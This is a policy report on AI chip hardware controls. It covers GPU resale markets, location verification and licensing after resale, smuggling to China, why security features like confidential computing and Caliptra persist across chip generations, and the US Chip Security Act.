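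Other chips go through brokers to smaller cloud firms, startups and ordinary companies. In July 2026 the marketplace Compute Exchange began matching buyers and sellers of used and refurbished GPUs, mostly A100s and H100s. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), the company had received requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. These are the company's own figures and count requests rather than completed sales.

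In October 2026, a vendor called Core 4 Solutions offered 300 racks containing 9,600 A100s for $59.7 million in a single eBay listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*.

A change in the law can put accelerators on the resale market years before they are obsolete, even when the sellers are not replacing them. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced accelerators, and within days sellers were offering thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips. The chips were intended for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to Stan (2026) in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*.

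Little is known about where replaced accelerators finally end up. Repair shops take parts from dead boards and recyclers destroy what is left, but there seems to be no public count of either. Some hardware sits in storage. Linda Li of the electronics-recovery company Re-Teck argues that operators need to plan a second use for equipment before they install it, or they may end up with valuable machines standing idle (Vincent 2026, *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). Owners can also lend idle chips to networks that pool hardware from homes, offices and universities. Yardeni Research, in a note quoted by Fortune, could not find out how many GPUs these networks contain.

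### Prices for used chips

There is no reliable public record of completed sales. The available figures are dealers' estimates, asking prices and press reports:

| Hardware | Price | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Used A100 | $2,800 to $4,500 | Dealer's estimate, April 2026 |
| A100 in the eBay cluster, with its share of the servers | about $6,200 | Asking price, October 2026 |
| A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory | $9,490 | Marketplace display, condition not stated |
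| H100 | $25,860 | Marketplace display, condition not stated |
| A100 server in China | up to $82,000 | Reported black-market price, June 2026 |

The lowest figures come from *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) by Standard Mobile Company, a dealer. The company also estimates that AI upgrades will displace business GPUs worth $4.2 billion on the second-hand market in 2025 and 2026, and says the largest technology companies are retiring clusters barely two years old. That last claim fits poorly with how long the big clouds kept the V100 (eight years) and the P100 (nine). The marketplace prices come from Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, a web page where some figures are labelled as illustrative.

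Rents give a rough check on these prices. At the 2026 rents and running costs given earlier, an A100 rented out 70% of the time earns about $2,800 to $6,200 a year after power and colocation. A buyer who paid the dealer's highest price of $4,500 would recover it in 9 to 19 months, not counting repairs or the cost of a server. That is very quick for a chip that might run for another five years. Either buyers expect rents to fall, or the dealer's figures are too low for a good A100, perhaps because they include the version with less memory.

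H100s and H200s may hold their value better than earlier chips did. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares the H200 with the B300 at late-2025 prices. Per dollar, the H200 provided about 70% of the B300's 8-bit computing speed, which matters most for training, and similar memory bandwidth, which matters most for running finished models. A used H200 sold at a discount would provide more of both per dollar.

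The supply of used chips will probably grow fast. If the first owners sell their chips after six years, those sold in 2029 will have been installed in 2023, when additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold.

### Why large racks are harder to resell

An A100 card fits into a slot in an ordinary server, and an eight-GPU server fits into an ordinary rack. The servers in the eBay cluster each have eight A100s, two processors and a terabyte of memory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026). A broker could split the cluster into 1,200 lots and sell each to a different buyer.

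Nvidia's newest large systems are much harder to split up. A GB300 NVL72 is one liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs. According to HardverFokusz.hu, a new one costs up to $6.5 million, or about $90,000 per GPU. The GPUs share boards with the server's main processors and exchange data through switches and cabling built into the rack. A tray removed from the rack loses those connections and does not fit an ordinary server.

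The buyer also needs a suitable building. The eBay cluster has an average of 32 A100s per rack, which draw about 13 kilowatts at full load. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs needs at least 72 kilowatts for the GPUs alone, at the B200's rating of one kilowatt each. Moving the rack means draining the coolant, transporting more than a tonne of equipment and connecting it to another cooling system without leaks. A small cloud firm in a rented hall can take a few used H100 servers but probably not one of these racks.

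Few of these racks are old enough for anyone to have replaced them, so their resale value is still a guess. Stoa already shows a price of $67,400 for the GPUs in the previous version, the GB200, which suggests that at least one marketplace expects to trade them. If resale proves difficult, more racks will stay with their first owner until they are scrapped, which will also end their controls. The racks that are resold will go to the few companies with modern liquid-cooled halls, which a regulator could track fairly easily.

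### What the new owner does not inherit

A used H100 still has its identity keys and start-up check when it reaches the buyer, but a careful seller wipes the server's drives, which deletes the monitoring program. The buyer needs a vendor account to reinstall the program, and a reason to do it.

Nvidia's new requirement to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service, applies to neoclouds outside the United States. If one of them sells its old servers to a university or a car manufacturer, the requirement as announced would not cover the buyer, which is not a neocloud. The chips could still produce signed statements, but nobody would request them.

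Vendors and governments have trouble controlling later transfers even when the chips are new. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other Nvidia customers, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that US export officials have no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the initial export. A second-hand sale several years later adds at least one more transfer to track.

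### A location-reporting chip with an unregistered owner

Suppose a cloud company has registered 1,000 accelerators that can prove where they are, and sells them all in 2032. Buyers register 900 of them, and recyclers scrap another 60. The last 40 go to owners who never register them, perhaps because they bought from a broker who didn't mention registration.

A chip can respond to a location check only if somebody connects it to the internet and runs the software that relays the server's challenge. If a company sells 100 chips, and 60 are destroyed while the other 40 are used without that connection or software, the regulator gets no response from any of them and can't tell which are still in use. The last known location of all 100 is the seller's building.

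Better records would help more than better chips. If recyclers had to report the serial number of each accelerator they destroy, the list of missing chips would shrink from 100 to 40, and inspectors might trace those 40 through sales records. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise concludes that location checks would work better when combined with a central chip registry.

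If the 40 chips do respond, the regulator learns where they are but not who controls them. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running services for a US company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Under a bill now before Congress, companies would receive the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. But to recognize that a resold chip is in the wrong place, a company has to know where it should be, which requires knowing about the sale.

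So the control does not end when the chip is sold, but it can easily stop being useful. If one of the 40 owners registers in 2034, the control can become useful again, because the chip can prove its location with the same keys.

### A licensed chip that the buyer cannot renew

The new owner of a licensed chip has a stronger reason to come forward, because the chip stops doing useful work without a valid licence. Suppose each licence lasts 90 days and the seller ships the chips 30 days after the last renewal. If the broker takes 45 days to test and deliver them, the buyer receives them with 15 days left on the licence. If the body that signs licences needs 60 days to vet a new owner, the chips will be throttled for 45 days even if the buyer applies on delivery and is approved. The body may also refuse, or may no longer support a chip that old.

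In the RAND design mentioned earlier, a GPU without a licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. An H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour would do less than three cents' worth of work an hour. That would not cover its electricity, so the chip would be worth only as much as its parts, even though it was physically sound.

Buyers would allow for this risk in what they offer. Let V be the value of the chip with a licence, S its value as parts and p the buyer's chance of getting the licence renewed. A buyer who is indifferent to risk should offer at most

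p × V + (1 − p) × S.

With V = $10,000 and S = $500, a well-known cloud company that is 95% sure of renewal can offer $9,525. A startup in a country with poor access to the signing body, and a 50% chance of renewal, should offer no more than $5,250, so the chips will go to the cloud company. Poorer buyers would be harmed mostly by being outbid for hardware they could otherwise afford, and less by buying chips that later stop working.

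### Locked phones and laptops

Refurbishers already have this problem with Apple's Activation Lock, which ties an iPhone or a recent Mac to its owner's Apple account. When someone erases the device and sets it up again, it contacts Apple's servers and stays unusable until the previous owner enters a password or releases the lock. Apple introduced the feature to make stolen phones worthless.

The lock also affects devices that nobody stole. An owner who donates a phone without signing out leaves the refurbisher with a working device that nobody can set up. Refurbishers have complained for years that this forces them to break up working iPhones and MacBooks for parts. Apple can remove the lock for someone with proof of purchase, but a refurbisher who bought a pallet of mixed devices from a recycler rarely has the original receipts.

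Large owners should release their accelerators more reliably than people sign out of their old phones. A company selling 1,000 chips has a contract with the buyer and millions of dollars at stake, so it would normally arrange the release before shipping. The comparison with phones fits better when chips have passed through several brokers in small lots, or when the first owner has gone bankrupt and has no staff left to release them. The signing body might also refuse a legitimate owner for political reasons, a problem that phones mostly lack.

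### Used and new chips in China

Diversion to China matters most to US policy, and the largest figures are for China. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is unattributed in the interview, but it is consistent with the median of 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

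Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. The first scaled up the cases found in indictments and press investigations, assuming that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Combining the two gave 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million for both years together. CNAS (2025) had estimated about 140,000 for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. These figures come from models built on thin evidence. McGuire reports that senators could not get a number from Jensen Huang when he testified to the Senate on December 3, 2026.

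None of these estimates separates used chips from new ones, but the details suggest that most were new, so the 450,000 figure does not measure where replaced accelerators go. Known cases in Epoch AI's list add up to about 157,000 chips. Two allegations account for 130,000 of them, one about servers made by the US company Supermicro and the other about Megaspeed's imports. Both involve mostly Blackwell chips that had only just come onto the market. Fewer than 500 chips in the list are A100s. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the smuggled chips were from the Hopper generation and the rest were A100s, which implies roughly 29,000 A100s. Some of those may have been second-hand, but Nvidia was still making the A100 that year.

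*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research organization C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for a total of $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Kondi considers these figures almost certainly too low because they include only chips named in the report's source documents.

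China has a market for old chips. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June 2026 that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price. By December, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), dealers in Shenzhen had sold out of the B300, and buyers who wanted hardware immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. Any A100 on sale by then was either used or at least two years old. Many may never have been smuggled, since Chinese companies could import the chip freely until the United States restricted its export to China in late August 2022.

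Some of these chips return to service through repair. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware review channel, found independent shops in China that salvage valuable components from the failed circuit boards of banned GPUs. It is one of the few first-hand accounts of this trade, but it doesn't show how large the trade is. Because of such salvage, a failed board is poor evidence for a regulator that the processor has failed too. An owner who reports a failed accelerator as scrapped may be right about the board while the processor, with its identity keys, goes back into service elsewhere.

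### Who ends up with the old controls

Resale lengthens the life of a control that works entirely inside the chip. For example, a fixed limit on how many other accelerators a chip can connect to applies for nine years if the chip spends six years with its first owner and three with its second. A control that depends on the owner's cooperation gains less from resale. If only half of second owners register their chips, location reporting works for an average of seven and a half years, although the hardware that supports it lasts for nine. A licence still applies after the sale, but refusing to renew it ends the chip's useful life along with the control.

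The order in which buyers get new hardware also determines who is still subject to an old control. Suppose designers drop a control from new chips in 2028. The richest companies buy the new chips first and sell their old ones. By 2034, the chips that still have the control belong mostly to small cloud firms, universities and buyers in poorer countries. If the control was meant to limit frontier training, this is nearly the reverse of what its designers wanted, because these owners are the least able to train a frontier model.

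Second-hand buyers are the last to come under a new control because their older chips lack it. Those chips may even sell for more as a result, since firms that want to avoid the control could pay extra for used hardware. Poorer buyers would then be outbid again.

Much of the burden on second owners is paperwork, which designers could easily reduce. A seller could transfer the registration and the licence in one signed message before shipping the chip. If the seller has disappeared, the signing body could accept proof of purchase from the current owner and issue a short-term licence while it checks that proof.

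## What carries a feature into the next chip generation

Designers usually start a new accelerator from the last one, reworking the parts that limit its speed and copying much of the rest. A security feature can pass through several generations this way without anyone arguing for it, as long as nobody has a strong reason to remove it.

### Why designers keep a feature

Copying a working circuit into the next chip takes little work, whereas removing it means checking everything connected to it. Nvidia's confidential computing grew out of a copied feature, a protected region of memory in its graphics chips that kept people from copying Hollywood films during playback. Engineers realized that the same mechanism could protect other data, and with new firmware they turned it into a trial version of confidential computing for the Ampere generation.

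A feature is harder to remove once programs use it, because those programs stop working on a chip without it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that in Nvidia's confidential mode, a GPU runs customers' programs only after a successful attestation. But owners can leave that mode off, and those who do would not notice if the next generation of chips lacked it.

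Large buyers can require a feature in their specifications. Caliptra, a shared design for a root of trust, began in 2022 with Microsoft and Google among its founders. Soon afterward, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that both companies would require a root of trust based on it in every processor, networking chip and storage controller supplied to their data centers, in which case a supplier that left it out would lose the order. Sellers can also set conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers must join a monitoring program to qualify for official partner status with Nvidia.

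Certification discourages changes to a chip's encryption circuitry. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data have to use modules that an accredited laboratory has tested under a standard called FIPS 140. Testing is slow, so a designer with a certified circuit block has good reason to reuse it unchanged. The designer could drop the block without a new test, but would lose the customers who need the certificate.

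Shared standards make other companies depend on a feature too. If an Intel processor checks an Nvidia GPU using a common procedure, Nvidia can't drop the procedure without affecting Intel's customers.

### Path dependence

Economists use the term path dependence when early choices, even accidental ones, make later alternatives more expensive. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the typewriter keyboard as an example. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work, but hardly anyone switched.

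Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, made a mathematical model of the process. Some buyers naturally prefer technology A and others prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. A buyer who prefers B will still choose A if

r × (users of A − users of B) > d,

where r is the value that each existing user adds and d is how much more the buyer would like B if both had the same number of users. With r = 0.1 and d = 3, this happens once A leads by more than 30 users. Sooner or later chance gives one technology such a lead, and from then on everybody chooses it, including those who would have been better off if the other had won.

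A feature inside a chip can become entrenched in a similar way. In an example with invented figures, a designer would save $20 million per generation by leaving out attestation. Each cloud company that has built a service on it would have to spend $2 million on a substitute and would demand a discount of that amount on the new chips. If three companies depend on attestation in the first generation, dropping it costs the designer $6 million in discounts and still saves $14 million. If 15 depend on it by the third generation, the discounts come to $30 million and dropping it loses the designer $10 million, even though the feature itself has not improved.

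Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) attacked the theory in *The Fable of the Keys*, arguing that the Navy study was unreliable, that Dvorak may have been involved in it, and that a 1956 government test had found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued more generally that when a better alternative is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can profit by organizing the switch. Costly lock-in should therefore be rare, and a feature that survives may simply be worth keeping.

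This objection has some force for accelerators. Typists and offices were too numerous to coordinate a change of keyboard, but Nvidia designs the GPU, its driver and the attestation service, and a few large cloud companies buy much of the output. Nvidia could replace its own attestation system within a generation or two, but a procedure built into other companies' processors and switches would be much harder for it to abandon.

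### Confidential computing from Hopper to Rubin

Nvidia has kept confidential computing for three generations and extended it each time:

| Generation | Most GPUs protected together | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | Trial version only | Secrecy for data, but not for program code |
| Hopper | Eight, with unencrypted links between them | Attestation and encrypted traffic between GPU and CPU |
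| Blackwell | Eight | Encrypted links between GPUs, and a faster encrypted path to the CPU |
| Rubin | 72, in one rack | Protection across all the rack's CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections |

The trial on Ampere could not stop an attacker from altering data or code. A full version needed new hardware, which the engineers requested late in the H100's development. Nvidia opened early access in July 2023 and general access in February 2024.

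On Hopper, the GPU cannot read the protected memory of the server's main processor, so the two exchange encrypted data through a "bounce buffer" in ordinary memory. One side encrypts the data and puts it there, and the other copies and decrypts it. This limited transfers to about 4 gigabytes a second when the feature first came out, a small fraction of what the connection could carry. Hopper's eight-GPU mode also left traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic, and with a suitable CPU it doesn't need the bounce buffer.

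A feature can carry over to the next chip but be missing from the system that customers buy. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU supports confidential computing, but the Grace CPU in Nvidia's large Blackwell racks did not yet work with it in April 2025. A company that replaced its H100 servers with those racks could have lost the feature and regained it only with Rubin. Rubin extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which Nvidia (2026) calls a first for a rack-scale system.

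Customers seem to want the feature. Petrie and colleagues attribute its development to demand for better protection of models and data. In May 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed 11 cloud providers that were adopting it, including CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and IBM Cloud. Nvidia also said production shipments of Vera Rubin would begin in the fall.

Petrie and colleagues also expected US export rules to have this effect. A framework issued in January 2025 would have imposed security requirements on some foreign data centers from 2026, but the government abandoned it that May. Nvidia extended confidential computing anyway. This is only modest evidence that commercial demand is enough, because Nvidia may have started work on Rubin's version before the framework existed. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change to an Nvidia architecture takes three years from design to rollout, which would put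 the start around 2023.

Nvidia built confidential computing to protect a customer from the machine's owner, not to control what the customer does. For AI laboratories with dedicated machines, Nvidia's current documentation recommends an arrangement in which the laboratory has to trust its own administrators but not the infrastructure's owner. A regulator checking a laboratory's claims would also need protection against those administrators. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, but a government trying to defeat a control could well mount one. The feature carried from Hopper to Rubin is therefore a useful foundation for a control, but it still lacks much of what a control would need.

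### How other equipment relies on attestation

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF, defines the messages one device uses to check another. A server's CPU requests the GPU's certificates, which lead back to a manufacturer's key. The CPU sends a random number and the GPU signs it, which proves that the GPU holds the matching private key and isn't replaying an old answer. The CPU can also request signed measurements, which are digital fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and settings, and compare them with expected values. The two devices can then agree on a secret key and encrypt what they send each other.

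A second standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), covers what a device may do after passing the check. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area in which a customer's programs run. Under TDISP, a GPU gets direct access to the protected memory only after it has locked its settings and the customer's software has then checked its identity and measurements through SPDM. If someone changes the locked settings afterward, the GPU loses that access. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), protects data on the wires between the GPU and the protected memory.

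TDISP works only if both the CPU and the GPU support it, and any switch between them has to pass the encrypted traffic through. Several companies therefore have to support the same feature, and each one's work loses value if another stops. This mutual dependence is the closest parallel in accelerators to the one between typists and offices in David's example.

Intel already has a service that depends on Nvidia's hardware. The service can check the protected area on a CPU and the attached Nvidia GPU in one procedure, and it supports both the H100 and the B200 (Intel, 2026). If a later Nvidia GPU had no attestation, the service could still check the CPU, but customers would have no evidence about the chip that does most of their computing.

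### Caliptra

To support SPDM, a chip designer needs a root of trust to hold the keys and sign the measurements. Companies used to build their own, which made the designs hard to compare. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that any chip company can put into its products. Microsoft says it established the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia.

The block records fingerprints of the firmware and settings a chip starts up with, and signs them with a key unique to that chip. It can also sign the chip's SPDM replies. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that hosts the project, covers CPUs, GPUs, network cards and storage drives. It puts the block's size at about a quarter of a square millimeter, or 0.03% of the area of an H100, so saving silicon is a poor reason to remove it.

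Designers are supposed to use Caliptra's published circuit and firmware unmodified, so that new products don't have to start from scratch. According to CHIPS Alliance's presentation *Caliptra* (2025), the four founding companies form the project's technical committee and settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. If each has one vote, no single founder can block a change or force one through. The committee also licenses the Caliptra trademark. A company could still leave Caliptra out of its own chips, since the vote covers only the common design.

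According to the specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. It doesn't name the models, so it is unclear whether Google's TPUs are included. Axiado, which makes security chips for servers, has integrated Caliptra into a control unit and demonstrated it with two generations of AMD server processors. Nvidia, which sells the most accelerators, helped found the project, but the specification lists no commitment for its GPUs. For now, Caliptra is better evidence about AMD, Google and Microsoft than about Nvidia.

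Caliptra was still active in late 2026. Version 2.1 came out in October 2025, and a year later CHIPS Alliance announced conference sessions on Caliptra and a related project, with speakers from Intel and Marvell as well as the four founders. However, the design is not meant to resist attacks that open the chip's package, which a state with a good laboratory could carry out.

Caliptra also makes resale easier. Each chip has a permanent identity from its manufacturer and a renewable one that a buyer can replace. A registry would have to identify chips by the permanent identity, because it would lose track of resold chips if it used the renewable one.

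### Which chips Nvidia's location software supports

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, but according to Nvidia it offers attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin. It does not cover Ampere, although many A100s may stay in service into the 2030s.

Intel's service accepts attestations from the H100, so a complete lack of the hardware does not explain Hopper's exclusion. According to *RPM Installation*, Nvidia's guide to installing Fleet Intelligence, the program performs the check on machines that are not in confidential mode. This allows it to cover ordinary data centers. Hopper may be excluded because it cannot provide the evidence in a suitable form outside that mode. Nvidia told Reuters that Blackwell has more advanced verification features than Hopper or Ampere, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling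 concerns*.

Without a signed check of the chip, a location report depends more on the honesty of whoever runs the server. The control is therefore strongest on the newest hardware for now. That could change if Nvidia stopped maintaining the program, and no standard requires it to continue.

Some people at Nvidia will soon have a professional interest in continuing built-in controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that a new chief compliance officer will answer to both Jensen Huang and the board. Nvidia also supports efforts in Congress to write the new remote-access rules into law. Bloomberg's reporters, whom Stanciuc cites, saw this as a shift from its earlier opposition to tighter controls. Having changed its position under political pressure, Nvidia could change it again if the pressure eased.

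### Keeping the capacity without the rule

SPDM lets a GPU prove which firmware it is running. The standard doesn't specify which firmware is acceptable, who may ask for proof or what happens if the check fails. Those rules are in other software, contracts and laws. Supporting SPDM in the next generation of chips keeps the capacity for control, but each rule has to be maintained separately.

Suppose a government requires accelerators to prove their identity every day and to stop any training run above 10²⁶ operations. The identity check uses SPDM, and the limit uses a custom meter and throttle. The next generation supports SPDM because cloud customers expect it, but the designer drops the meter and the throttle because no customer wanted them. The daily check works on the new chips from the first day, but the training limit is gone, and a firmware update may not be able to restore it because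 the throttle was a circuit.

Reporting rules are easier to restore after a lapse. If the government stopped asking for the daily proof in 2030 and wanted it again in 2034, it could resume asking, provided that the manufacturer still published the reference values for comparison. Chips would still be able to produce the proof because that capability would have remained in the standard for commercial reasons.

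This weakens the hope that chip replacement will remove a control that turns out to be harmful. Replacing the chips could end a bad training limit and still leave every new accelerator able to identify itself to the next government that asks. Anyone who objects to that ability would have to persuade chip companies to remove a feature their customers use.

### Four features of earlier chips

Intel included a Processor Serial Number in the Pentium III, which went on sale in February 1999. Programs could read the 96-bit number, and Intel wanted online shops to use it to recognize customers and companies to use it to track their computers. Privacy groups called for a boycott before the launch because websites could also use it to follow people. Intel supplied a tool to turn the number off, but a German computer magazine reported that software could turn it back on. Few programs ever depended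 on the number, and AMD, Intel's main rival, did not offer one. In April 2000, news reports revealed that Intel would leave the number out of its next processor, the Pentium 4, which came out that November. Pentium IIIs already sold kept the number until their owners discarded them.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, let a program keep code and data in a protected area that even the operating system could not read. The approved programs for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC required it, and the messaging service Signal used it on servers to match users' contacts without seeing them. Researchers repeatedly found ways to extract the protected data, including the Foreshadow attack of 2018. Around 2021 Intel dropped SGX from new consumer processors, so people who bought them could not play those discs with the approved software. In the same year it expanded SGX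 in its Xeon server processors. Cloud companies were selling services based on SGX, whereas most PC owners had probably never heard of it. Security flaws alone don't explain why Intel kept SGX only in servers, since they had affected both kinds of chip.

Nvidia's mining limiter restricted what a GPU could compute. The GeForce RTX 3060, launched in February 2021, detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved their speed. Nvidia wanted to keep miners from buying up cards intended for gamers, and sold separate cards for mining. The next month it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. Nvidia put a new version of the limiter in more cards from May, but by August a mining program had raised limited cards to about 70% of their full speed, and in May 2022 another program removed the limit completely. No other product depended on the limiter.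 In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and in October Nvidia released the RTX 4090 without the limiter, which had lasted a single generation.

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor that stores keys and records which software a computer started with. Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded an alliance in 1999 to develop it, and business computers began to include it in the early 2000s. Critics such as Richard Stallman, founder of the free-software movement, feared that companies would use such technology to decide which programs people could run. In 2007 Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption began to use the TPM, and the US Defense Department started to require one in new computers. Microsoft made TPM 2.0 compulsory for most new Windows 10 models in 2016 and for Windows 11 in 2021. By then, a PC maker that left it out would have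 lost the right to sell a standard Windows machine. The TPM's functions also carried over when many manufacturers moved them from a separate chip into the main processor.

The TPM and the server version of SGX stayed where paying customers or important software depended on them. Almost no customers or software depended on the serial number or the mining limiter, and each disappeared at the next major design. That fits the theory of path dependence, but Blu-ray owners depended on SGX and lost it anyway, so the customers or software that depend on a feature must also matter to the manufacturer.

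Four hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate how likely a feature is to survive. All four are well known because they caused disputes, whereas designers carry over or drop many features without outsiders noticing. It is also uncertain whether software companies' reliance on a feature causes it to survive, because they may build on it only after its maker has signaled that it will stay. Three of the cases come from PC processors, whose buyers are very different from the few companies that buy most accelerators. None of the features began as a government restriction that a hostile state was trying to defeat.

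### What pushes a feature out

Cost is the most obvious reason to remove a feature. Caliptra takes up very little silicon, but engineers have to test it in each new chip and make sure it doesn't delay the release. More ambitious controls cost more. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from national leaders. For an H100 that costs $40,000 including its share of the server and network, those limits are $400 to $800, $2,000 and $8,000. A device costing $1,500 per accelerator would be within the limit for regulation but above the one for typical circumstances, so designers would probably drop it once the regulation expired.

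A security flaw can also end a feature, but often it leads to repairs. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems. Someone with these keys could also undermine the confidential mode of attached Nvidia GPUs. Intel and AMD treated such physical attacks as outside the scope of their products' protections, and neither withdrew its technology. Reusing a design block copies its flaws, so if several companies share one design, a single mistake can appear in all their chips, though more people are also looking for it.

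Foreign buyers may refuse a chip they suspect another government can monitor or disable. The Chinese regulator's summons in 2025 gave Nvidia a reason to keep its location feature optional, and the feature stayed optional for about a year before Nvidia made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds. By then, pressure from Washington evidently mattered more to the company. Nvidia could have decided differently if China had still been buying its best chips freely, since it would have had more sales to lose.

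Competition is probably the strongest pressure to remove a control that can stop a chip from working. If a buyer sees a 5% annual chance of losing the use of a $40,000 accelerator through a failed renewal or a political dispute, the expected loss is $2,000 in the first year, far more than the price of a small security block. A rival chip without the control could be somewhat slower and still be the better purchase. Buyers may accept the risk as long as Nvidia's chips are well ahead. If AMD or Huawei offered similar performance without the control, Nvidia would have to lower its price or remove the control.

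Designers face much less competitive pressure to drop a verification feature that customers already use. Caliptra reduces that pressure further, since AMD, Google and Microsoft have all committed to the same block and none gains an advantage by spending less on it. No comparable agreement covers throttles or training limits, so the first designer to drop one would gain customers from the others unless a law required them all to keep it.

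## Laws that attach a control to every new chip

A law can take the decision about a control away from chip designers by banning the sale of new accelerators that lack it. A designer who left the control out would save some engineering work but lose the market. Replacing old chips would then keep the control in use, because every new chip would have to comply when it went on sale. Supporters would need to pass the law only once, after which opponents would have to get it repealed or persuade an agency to make an exception.

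The closest real example of a law that attaches a control to every new chip is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling that Congress could pass in December 2026. Its wording is looser than a requirement to build trackers into chips, which is how people often describe it.

### What the bill would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). Both versions would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could check whether anyone had illegally diverted them.

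The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. One option is a periodic audit, in which somebody visits the buyer's data center and counts the chips. Another is a periodic statement from a company headquartered in the United States that all its chips are accounted for, if Commerce is satisfied that the company keeps secure control of them through repair and disposal. A third is location verification with timed signals from trusted servers. Commerce can also accept any other method it finds convincing and can set different requirements for different regions and companies.

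A chip with no added features can therefore comply. If Commerce accepted audits everywhere, Nvidia could legally remove every location feature from its next generation, and the same auditors would count the new chips. The mandate would still require a check on every new chip, but it would guarantee little about the hardware.

Audits are also a weak check if the owner knows when they will happen. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound, though Rehman has no legal training. Commerce could address it by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

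The bill's drafters tried to distance it from off switches. The June version states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Strictly read, this doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them.

### Which chips come under it

The bill identifies the chips it covers by their classification numbers in US export rules, mainly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Commerce defines 3A090 by performance. Under the thresholds it set in October 2023, a chip's score is the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips that score 4,800 or more are included, as are some lower-scoring chips that pack enough performance into a small area.

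The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992. The H100's is about 16,000. Any faster successor for data centers would come under the bill without a new vote in Congress. The bill also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", which would make it harder to avoid the bill on a technicality.

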